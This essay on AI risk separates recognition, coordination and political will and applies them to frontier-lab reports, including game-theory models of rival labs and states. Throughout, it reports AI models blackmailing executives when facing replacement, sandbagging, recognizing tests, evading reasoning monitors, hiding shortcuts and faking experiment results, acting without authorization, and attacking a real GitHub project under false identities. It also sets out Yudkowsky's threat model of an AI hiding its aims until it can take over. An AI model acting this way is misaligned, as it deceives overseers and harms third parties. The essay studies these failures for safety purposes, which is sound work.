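# Competence, coordination and political will as separate parts of civilizational adequacy

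## What civilizational adequacy means and the three claims inside it

Civilizational adequacy is a society's current capacity to do what a given danger requires, and to do it in time. The phrase comes up mostly in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, called the frontier labs, build the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their work may lead to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise, and present methods for it are imperfect. If alignment needs more time than the labs are leaving for it, somebody has to slow down, and the dispute about adequacy is largely about whether anybody would.

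Suppose that in March the safety team at a frontier lab finds signs that the newest model behaves well only when it detects a test. The team is right to worry, and a larger model of the same kind would be dangerous. In April the head of the lab starts training the larger model on schedule. She may have read a two-line summary that made the finding look like a routine bug, and would have stopped had she understood it. Or she may have understood it, but a rival is two months behind her and she thinks the rival will build the same thing if she stops. Or she may have understood it and all her rivals offered to stop with her under inspection, but she refused because she would rather run the risk than give up a year's revenue and the chance to be first.

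An outsider would see the same thing in all three cases, that training began in April, but the remedies have little in common. Better reporting inside the lab would have been enough for the leader who misread the summary. It would not help the leader worried about her rival, who needs an agreement she can verify. The leader who turned her rivals down already has the facts and the offer, so someone would have to change what she wants or take the decision away from her. Two people can therefore agree that civilization is inadequate to AI but disagree about the cause and the remedy.

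### Where the word comes from

The word took on this sense in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Yudkowsky is a decision theorist and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, but the book is about when one person can reasonably expect to do better than the experts and institutions around them. To answer that, he separates three properties of social systems.

A price is efficient relative to an observer when that observer cannot predict its average movement. A large company's share price may jump tomorrow, but anyone who could predict which way it would move on average could profit, and thousands of traders looking for that profit have already used up the opportunity.

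Inexploitability is a weaker claim. It means that there is no easy money to be made from a price, even if the price is wrong. House prices in a boom town can be too high, and careful people may know it, but they cannot profit by betting against a particular house because there is no practical way to borrow it, sell it and buy it back cheaper.

Adequacy concerns whether people have already taken the obvious opportunities to get something widely wanted, which need not be money. In Yudkowsky's example, a part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if somebody has already taken every obvious opportunity to save that many lives at that price. "Adequate" has no definite meaning until someone specifies both the good and the cost.

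His main example of inadequacy is the intravenous feeding of infants who cannot digest food. For decades, the standard American formula took all its fat from soybean oil. In a clinical trial he cites, 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. As late as 2012, only one hospital in the United States could provide the better formula.

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three categories, which he admits are somewhat arbitrary, and the infants' case involves all three. The first is that the people who decide are not the people who benefit. A scientist who ran the large confirming study would get little credit for it, since journals reward discoveries. The second is asymmetric information. Someone who knows about the danger cannot make their warning sound different from the hundreds of others competing for the public's attention.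 The third and most important is bad equilibria, in which everyone responds sensibly to everyone else and the result is still poor. Researchers try to publish in prestigious journals because hiring committees look at those journals, the committees look at them because the strongest researchers publish there, and anyone who changes course alone loses out.

Bad equilibria fit the lab leader best, since the leader who fears her rival is in something very like one. But Yudkowsky is mainly interested in cases where a better stable state exists, one that everybody would stay in once they reached it. Some races have no such state. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so joint restraint collapses unless something enforces it. A claim about coordination among AI developers has to cover that possibility too.

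Asymmetric information describes the leader who got the poor summary, because people in her own building knew the truth. It does not cover a danger that nobody has detected, or evidence that everyone has seen and misread. Yudkowsky includes cognitive bias under this heading, by what he admits is a sleight of hand. He argues that if you can see a decision-maker's bias but cannot convince him of it, you hold information that he cannot get from you. That describes the frustrated adviser's position fairly, but it leaves out cases where nobody has noticed the bias.

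The leader who refuses the joint pause is the poorest match. She would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so she would benefit from stopping, yet she declines. Yudkowsky is most interested in the inadequacy that arises when many of the people involved would prefer a better outcome but something systemic blocks it. Plain unwillingness to make a sacrifice is near the edge of that scheme, since his examples are mostly improvements that require little sacrifice, such as a different oil or a five-item checklist. Slowing AI means later medicines, lost revenue and perhaps a lost lead over a hostile state. A society could adopt every easy improvement and still refuse to accept losses that large.

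### Three propositions and their tests

The claim that civilization is adequate, when applied to AI, contains three separate claims. Each can be tested by imagining a change to one fact about the actor's situation and asking whether the actor would then behave differently.

| | Proposition | It has failed if |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Those who decide come to hold accurate beliefs about the danger, in time to act on them. | the actor would slow down on learning the truth. |
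| Coordination | Rivals who would each slow down if the others did manage to do so together. | the actor knows the truth and would slow down only if its rivals did. |
| Political will | Those with the power to decide, given that they recognize the danger, are ready to bear the cost of slowing down. | the actor knows the truth and would not slow down even if all its rivals did. |

Recognition requires people to detect the danger, interpret the evidence correctly, and get the finding to those with authority. In the invented case, the safety team did the first two, but the full report never reached the leader, who would have stopped training if she had read it. The leader whose rival is two months behind has read the full report, and would stop if her rival did too. The leader who turned down the joint pause had both the full report and a rival willing to stop, but she continued training.

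The order of the tests matters because a refusal that can look like missing will may come from what the actor believes. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, describes actors who would rush forward whatever they expected others to do, and who would not even sign up for a regime in which everyone slows down. He attributes this behaviour to the actor's "values or beliefs", which covers both possibilities. His example is an actor who does not believe that the risk is real, and such a person might change their mind if shown the evidence. A refusal counts as a failure of will only if the actor would still refuse with full information.

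More than one of these failures can also occur at once. The leader who misread the summary might learn the truth and still carry on because of her rival. Correcting the misreading would then have exposed a second obstacle without changing the outcome. A good record on one proposition is therefore weak evidence about the other two, and fixing one failure may produce no visible improvement.

The words "if its rivals did" should refer to a joint slowdown that includes the lab itself, with verification, meaning some way for each party to check that the others are complying. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would most like to keep going while its rivals stop, so imagining only the rivals stopping makes it look unwilling, even though it might gladly accept a deal that bound everybody. A lab that would agree to the verified joint slowdown has a coordination problem, whereas one that would refuse it,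 knowing the danger, lacks the will.

Statements from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, come close to these tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. If he means it but is wrong about safety, Anthropic's continuing would be a failure only of recognition. A few months earlier, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic had used almost the same words as the coordination test, writing that, with working means of verification, it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

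The two statements are compatible. One concerns a danger so grave that a lab should stop even if no other lab does. The other concerns pausing to gain time, and Anthropic argues that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less in that case, since it would mainly change which lab leads. The same company can therefore face a recognition problem at one level of danger and a coordination problem at another.

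Many people in the industry think the obstacle is coordination. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They may well be right, but they are predicting how they or their employers would act in a situation that has not arisen. A lab with no will to slow down would have good reason to say that it was only waiting for the others. Until someone makes a real offer of a verified joint slowdown, it is hard to tell that lab from a sincere one.

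The actor could also be a government. If a government could overrule the leader who refuses the joint pause, her lack of will would not settle the matter for civilization as a whole. The same tests would then apply to the government: does it know, would it act only if rival governments did too, and would it act at all?

### Adequate to which problem

None of the three claims is true or false until someone specifies how hard the danger is to avoid. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, calls the underlying technical facts the problem profile. They include which kinds of training produce AI systems that scheme, working against their developers while seeming to cooperate, and how much competitive performance a developer gives up by keeping an AI's reasoning readable to humans. People are uncertain about these facts and do not control them. The competence profile is the range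 of problem profiles on which civilization would avoid failure. Civilization avoids failure, as Carlsmith defines it, if it keeps control of AI, whether it gains the main benefits of superintelligence or gives some of them up.

The overall chance of avoiding failure then depends on both:

$$P(\text{no failure}) = \sum_i P(\text{profile}_i)\times P(\text{no failure}\mid \text{profile}_i)$$

To illustrate how much the first factor matters, suppose, with made-up numbers, that there are only two possible profiles, a mild one that civilization would survive 95% of the time and a severe one that it would survive 10% of the time. Someone who gives the mild profile an 80% chance would put the overall chance of survival at 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78%. Someone who gives it a 20% chance would get 27%. The second person sounds far gloomier about civilization, even though both have the same opinion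 of governments and labs.

Carlsmith uses "competence" broadly to cover technical progress on safety, risk evaluation, and capability restraint, his term for steering, slowing or pausing AI development when safety requires it. Recognition, coordination and political will mainly affect risk evaluation and restraint. A civilization could be poor at all three and still survive if the technical work went well enough and the problem was mild.

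The problem profile also decides which of the three matters most. If safety needs a delay of a few weeks, one cautious leader with a small lead can provide it, whether or not her rivals would agree to anything. If it needs years, no such lead is long enough. Much of the disagreement between Eli Lifland and Amodei is about how long the technical problem will take. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though he grants that Amodei does not say so outright.

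Amodei objects to picturing AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. In Carlsmith's terms, the competence profile does depend on those choices. The problem profile is more like a dice roll, because choices do not change it, although they can make civilization able to survive more of the problem profiles it might face.

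Time belongs in the definition for a related reason. One of Yudkowsky's older examples is infections from central lines, the catheters that hospitals place in large veins. These infections used to kill about 60,000 American patients a year, and a short checklist that included hand-washing was known to cut them by half or more. Hospitals took many years to adopt such precautions widely, and when he looked again in 2015, infections had fallen by 43% nationwide. Patients died each year that hospitals delayed, but hospitals could still improve. An uncontrolled superintelligence might leave no such second chance, so a response that is slow but respectable by medical standards could be as bad as none.

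People in this debate fall roughly into two camps. Pessimists think AI catastrophe is the likely default. The most prominent are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who together wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Moderates, including Carlsmith and the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, take the risk seriously but think that avoiding catastrophe is a realistic or even likely outcome. These labels describe what people expect to happen, and we can't infer from them what anyone thinks of institutions. Carlsmith, for instance, finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote, in a line that Lawfare quotes, that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". These are two separate complaints, since a civilization that tried as hard as it could might still not find a solution. Not trying is a failure of adequacy,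 but his sentence leaves open whether people would fail to try because they did not see the danger, were waiting for one another, or were unwilling to make the sacrifices required.

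## Recognizing the danger

Recognizing a danger takes three steps: detecting a sign of it, interpreting the sign correctly, and getting the finding to the people who decide. Each step can fail while the other two work.

A false tip about a murder shows how easily a sign of danger can escape notice. In July 2026 Anthropic ran an evaluation in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to invent and carry out sample tasks on web pages. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes* (2026) recounts that the model found a page about an unsolved homicide, filled in the form with an invented lead and sent it to the police. Its instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not explicitly rule out submitting forms. The message went to spam, so it never reached investigators who might have questioned it. Anthropic described the case in a report in October and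 said it had strengthened its monitoring tools.

People can misinterpret a danger even when they all have the same records. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of that mistake, rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled it better, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The explanation matters because correcting the configuration would not be enough if a model will attack a real target whenever it can conclude that the target is simulated. The behavior would then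 recur even where every setting is right.

The invented lab leader who saw only a two-line summary is an example of the third step failing alone.

Recognizing a danger is also different from being able to fix it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of catastrophic risk from its own models, lists as a limitation that models may notice more often than researchers believe that they are being tested. Anthropic has no full remedy for this problem, but recognizing it still counts as a success, because people who know about a danger they cannot fix can at least slow down.

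A developer may remove a symptom without learning how large the underlying danger is. In 2025 researchers placed 16 models in fictional companies, gave them access to email and let them discover that someone planned to replace them or that the company's goals conflicted with their own. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. By May 2026 several later Claude models scored zero on the original test. According to Exame, Anthropic itself cautioned that the models' prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the result. The zero scores could mean that new training removed the disposition to blackmail, or only that the models had become familiar with that scenario.

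### Whether earlier systems can teach

Yudkowsky thinks that this kind of ambiguity is fatal. His argument, which he set out most fully in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), can be put in five steps:

1. The failure that matters most is an AI system deliberately taking control from humans in a way they cannot reverse.
2. A system with that aim has reason to wait until it would probably succeed. If it tried too early, its developers would notice and retrain it.
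3. Until then, it would behave much as a trustworthy system does, and it would do the same whenever it suspected a test.
4. Developers therefore gather their evidence from systems and situations in which the decisive failure does not appear. A fix that works there may not work on a system that is able to take over.
5. The first real trial comes when a system is strong enough to win. If it does win, nobody gets a second attempt.

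Much of the argument depends on the second step, which requires a system that has aims beyond the current task, understands its own situation and can keep those aims through further training. But deception is only part of Yudkowsky's case. Some problems could also be absent from weak systems because those systems don't yet have the relevant abilities. For example, researchers can't learn how a model would use the ability to run a company by studying one that can't keep track of a spreadsheet.

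In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts the fifth step. He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that an AI takeover could be abrupt and leave little chance to resist. But he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to a different claim, that developers can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

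He gives several reasons for thinking practice is possible. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study them. Interpretability research, which tries to read a network's internal workings, has standards that researchers know they cannot yet meet. Developers also train models continuously as ability rises, so no method has to work across a single leap from weak systems to vastly superhuman ones. He doubts that a system could hide its abilities for long, because training constantly selects for impressive performance. He expects that before any AI can design molecular machines, people will have seen AI do something slightly less impressive.

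That last reason addresses the worry about hidden abilities better than the worry about hidden intentions. A model can show everything it can do and still conceal what it would do if nobody could stop it. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception itself in advance. He grants that if they fail to solve it, they will not notice the other problems, but in that case they have already lost. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them in the ordinary way.

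This is a good reply to the idea that each concealed problem adds its own separate risk. It also makes a great deal depend on solving deception, the problem that most easily spoils the tests of its own solution. One way around this is to make a model misaligned on purpose and see whether the usual checks expose it. Anthropic uses evidence of this kind in its risk report, concluding from experience with deliberately adversarial training that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The strength of that evidence depends on whether a model that researchers have made deceptive resembles one that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

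The two views imply different things about the years before a catastrophe. If Yudkowsky is right, the record could look rather good. Developers would find and fix failures, scores would rise, models would get better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, and the catastrophe would come without a comparably serious warning. If Christiano is right, serious failures should first appear in small, clumsy forms. Testers would catch models deceiving or sabotaging, the failures would gradually become more severe, and what testers learned from one generation of models would help at least somewhat with the next.

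Better scores on familiar tests fit both accounts, so they do little to decide between them. Weak systems do show the relevant failures, which is more informative. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the blackmail study that Exame describes, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorization in 19 of 20 runs of one research scenario and concealed 11 of the interventions. In one run it altered files so that an experiment would appear to work without applying the intended treatment. The researchers had chosen scenarios likely to expose failures, and they warn that 20 runs per model cannot support a general ranking. Still, these failures are the sort of clumsy precursor that Christiano expects, and they count against the idea that there is nothing to study. Yudkowsky can reply that testers catch only the models that deceive badly, and catching more models would not answer that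 objection.

### Tests that models can recognize

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It weakens the second step of recognition, because testers may have a complete record of good behavior and still not know what it means. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic's August assessment also raised the concern that models may understand human monitoring better than researchers think. Models may also "sandbag", or underperform on purpose, possibly to improve their chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring they face.

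The problem has grown as models have advanced. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, raised a related concern in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), noting that tests might not reveal misaligned reasoning. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might be weakening the company's alignment assessment. That November, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which described the model's tests and risks. OpenAI's testers found more signs that the model knew when they were evaluating it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

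Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found much higher evaluation awareness in Google's newest model too, though the evidence was mixed on how much this affected the results. He quotes a passage where the model considers hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, but decides against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Someone who scored only the behavior would record a pass, even though the reason the model gave would not restrain it where it expected no researchers.

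The passage also supports the other side, since Google's testers could read it. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can search that text for signs of trouble. According to Mowshowitz, Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, but this hurts its performance on hard tasks. Monitors can inspect a model's real reasoning as long as the model has to write it out to do difficult work.

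Developers can damage this source of evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or getting a good grade without doing the task as intended, was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone watching only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, some of it only because the model had stopped mentioning shortcuts it still took.

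Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. The result fits Yudkowsky's fear well, because pressure against a visible fault partly taught the model to leave it out of its reasoning. Ordinary training was enough to cause this, without the model having a plan. But Google found and measured the effect, so it had some way of identifying shortcuts apart from the model's own account. This is the learning from earlier failures that Christiano has in mind. The lesson helps only if other labs follow it, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the exposure of models' reasoning to grading pressure among the issues it discusses from Anthropic's August report.

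### How much a finding of low risk is worth

Anthropic concluded in August that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026, up from its previous rating of "very low". Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight.

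Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Agreement on those terms is weaker than it sounds. A finding of low risk is informative only to the extent that the same method would have given a different answer had the risk been high. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

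$$P(\text{high}\mid \text{"low"}) = \frac{P(\text{"low"}\mid\text{high})\,P(\text{high})}{P(\text{"low"}\mid\text{high})\,P(\text{high}) + P(\text{"low"}\mid\text{not high})\,P(\text{not high})}$$

where "low" in quotation marks is the assessors' verdict. Take invented numbers and suppose that the chance of high risk beforehand is 10%, and that assessors return a verdict of "low" in 95% of the cases where the risk is not high. If they would also wrongly return it in 20% of high-risk cases, the verdict brings the chance of high risk down to about 2%. If they would wrongly return it in 80% of those cases, the chance falls only to about 9%, and the assessment has taught its readers almost nothing.

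Relying on limited capability also stops working as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Earlier in the year, a study summarized in METR's June progress report (2026) had already found agents inside AI companies completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's November model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but he is not convinced that the company's methodology would catch a step change in advance.

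Simple oversights also reduce confidence. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous uses, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Anthropic also missed one of the cybersecurity incidents at first. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during such a test, and disclosed three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January.

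In these cases, people had not looked in the right place. No AI had hidden anything, and a more thorough search helped. Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, though a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models.

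Evaluators have also become better at interpreting incidents. In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed to extract protected information from a simulated network and turned to a real software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It submitted malicious code and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic then restarted the model many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models. AISI also followed up by repeatedly telling Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no part in the test. The model often acknowledged the possible harm and carried on,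 and its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated.

The replays bear on a dispute about whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a paper on this question by Anthropic researchers, who gave models the same problems many times and found that errors became more scattered as tasks got harder. From this they predict that AI systems will cause something like industrial accidents and will pursue misaligned goals less consistently. Kinne objects that the method needs tasks with known correct answers, so it cannot show what happens in open-ended work.

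Mythos 5 certainly behaved consistently across the replays. Some of that consistency comes from the design, since every replay began at a point after which the model had originally attacked. But the other models faced similar conditions and mostly did not attack, so the starting point cannot explain all of it. The comparison makes it hard to blame the attack on bad luck or a faulty setting. Evaluators established this from a failed attack, well before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky's objection still applies in a narrower form, because a model that could tell it was in a replay might behave differently there.

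### No fire alarm

Even if testers find a clear sign and read it correctly, other experts may not agree in time. Yudkowsky made this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), starting from a 1960s psychology experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

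All the students had the same evidence, but those who were with others held back because reacting alone might look foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that the others hear it too, so people can leave without embarrassment. Yudkowsky argues that nothing will do the same for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). He expects experts to keep disagreeing about how near it is until very late, perhaps until it exists. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

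The essay is about when the technology will arrive, but the same reasoning applies to its dangers, and Christiano largely agrees with it there. He expects there may be no strong consensus about catastrophically risky systems until those systems already pose a meaningful existential risk each year. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, he adds, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it first. Researchers could learn what they need to know, but nothing obliges anyone to wait until they have. He therefore thinks the lack of forced feedback makes the institutional problem vastly harder and has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

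The International AI Safety Report, a survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty governments, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when evidence of a risk is incomplete. They may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures if they act early, but firm evidence may arrive too late to use if they wait for it.

One response is to write down a warning threshold before anyone reaches it. Anthropic has done this for the automation of AI research, where the fear is that AI systems will speed up the development of better ones. In the autumn, METR studied how far this had gone inside the company. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that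 AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Specialists then disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been reached. Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not triggered the threshold, a decision Mowshowitz disputes. If a threshold set in advance can produce this much argument among people who follow the subject full time, politicians are unlikely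 to get a clear signal from it.

Yudkowsky's claim has not fully held up. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, so many insiders were willing to voice alarm together before any catastrophe. However, their shared alarm is about where AI development is heading in general. To stop a particular training run, the people in charge need to believe that the model being trained is dangerous, and experts still disagree about how dangerous particular models are.

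### Getting the finding to those who decide

The companies that build the most advanced models are the first to have evidence about them, and they often release only a summary. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator with only the public version would have had a more favorable view of the monitoring, even though evaluators had found and understood the weakness.

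The terms of access matter for the same reason. Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it, although it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that Anthropic announced a newer, broader arrangement on October 15. The company had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and office space, and it has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. This should also help with detection, since the company found its fourth cybersecurity incident only because it was preparing records for outsiders.

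Good access does not guarantee that anyone acts on what is found. In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, was as well placed as anyone to bring findings to the company's leaders. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson resigned in the autumn and wrote that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. His departure shows that he was dissatisfied with the response, but it cannot show whether recognition, coordination or will had failed.

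Some of the secrecy comes from competition between developers, which better reporting would not remove. Anthropic redacted much of METR's study of its research speed, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He said that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was measuring. A company with no rivals would have much less reason to withhold that evidence.

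## Coordinating rival labs and states

A developer that understands the danger may still keep building because a rival would otherwise get there first. Whether the two could stop together depends on what each would do if it trusted the other to stop. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, has two simple models of this situation.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

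In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The name comes from two suspects whom the police question separately. Each can get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. If they promised each other to stay silent, someone else would have to enforce the promise.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so each hunter should stay if they expect the other to stay, and leave if they expect the other to leave. Both staying and both leaving are stable once the hunters expect them, so the hunters need confidence in each other to catch the stag.

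Carlsmith, drawing on work by the researcher Katja Grace, argues that the AI race, which people often treat as a prisoner's dilemma, can be closer to a stag hunt, because a country that wins a race to an uncontrollable superintelligence dies along with the loser. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If humanity survives a race, the winner dominates the order that follows. If neither country rushes, the order is somewhere between your country's dominance and the rival's.

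Carlsmith doesn't say how much better one order is than another, so these values are invented: extinction is worth 0 to you, an order led by your country 1, an order led by the rival 0.5, and a shared order 0.75. The example also assumes that if you rush, you get there first whatever the rival does. Rushing is then worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Going slow is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 if the rival goes slow too, but only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if the rival rushes.

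| Value to you | Rival goes slow | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slow | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.5 |

You should match whatever the rival does, as in the stag hunt. If *p* is your confidence that the rival will go slow, then going slow is the better choice when

$$0.675p + 0.2(1-p) > 0.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \frac{0.3}{0.475} \approx 0.63$$

By these numbers, a leader who is 60% confident that her rival will hold back should rush, even though she knows both countries would be better off if both went slow. At 70% confidence, she should hold back.

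The threshold depends on the assumptions. Assuming that rushing always wins overstates its value, because both sides can't come first. If both rush and each is equally likely to win, rushing is worth only 0.35, and the threshold falls to about 46%. Two hurried projects might also be more dangerous than one. If extinction were 80% likely when both rushed, rushing would be worth 0.15, less than the 0.2 from going slow, and going slow would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Carlsmith also mentions this possibility.

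A joint slowdown also has to reduce the risk by enough. If it reduced the risk only to 40%, it would be worth 0.45, less than the 0.5 from rushing alone, and with the coin toss the two countries would be in a true prisoner's dilemma. On these values, neither side would keep to the slowdown voluntarily unless it brought the risk below one third. Which game the rivals are in therefore depends partly on how much progress researchers can make on alignment with extra time.

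### A rival who sees no danger

The example assumes that both sides believe the same risk figures. Suppose instead that the rival's leader thinks the chance of extinction is 1% if she rushes and zero if everybody waits. She values rushing at 0.99 and the joint slowdown at 0.75. She would rush even if she were certain that you would hold back, and she would also turn down an enforceable treaty. Once you know this, you have almost no confidence that she will hold back, and your best reply is to rush too.

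The two countries then race, even though one of them understands the danger and would have gone slowly if its rival had thought the same. The race began because the other country didn't recognize the danger, though from outside it looks like a failure of coordination.

Recognizing a moderate risk may also not be enough to stop a rival's leader from rushing. If the joint slowdown still carries a 10% risk and she values the shared order at 0.75, she would prefer waiting with you to winning alone only if she put the risk of rushing above 32.5%. At 20% she would rush. The threshold depends heavily on how much she dislikes sharing. If she valued a shared order at 0.95, a risk above 14.5% would be enough to stop her.

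Carlsmith points out that a government might join a slowdown even if it doubts that AI could escape human control, because it worries that its rival will use AI to gain military supremacy or that terrorists will use it to make biological weapons.

### What would raise each side's confidence

Expectations can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt. If American officials keep saying that China will certainly cheat, Chinese officials have reason to expect an American rush and prepare their own. Carlsmith therefore thinks it matters that each side credibly signals its willingness to cooperate while cooperation is still possible.

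Each side also has to know that the other sees the danger, so private worry is not enough. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by lab employees, because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate.

One country could also move first. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project has produced the most detailed proposal for a US–China deal, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He argues in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the United States would give up less than it seems, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress and would slow with it.

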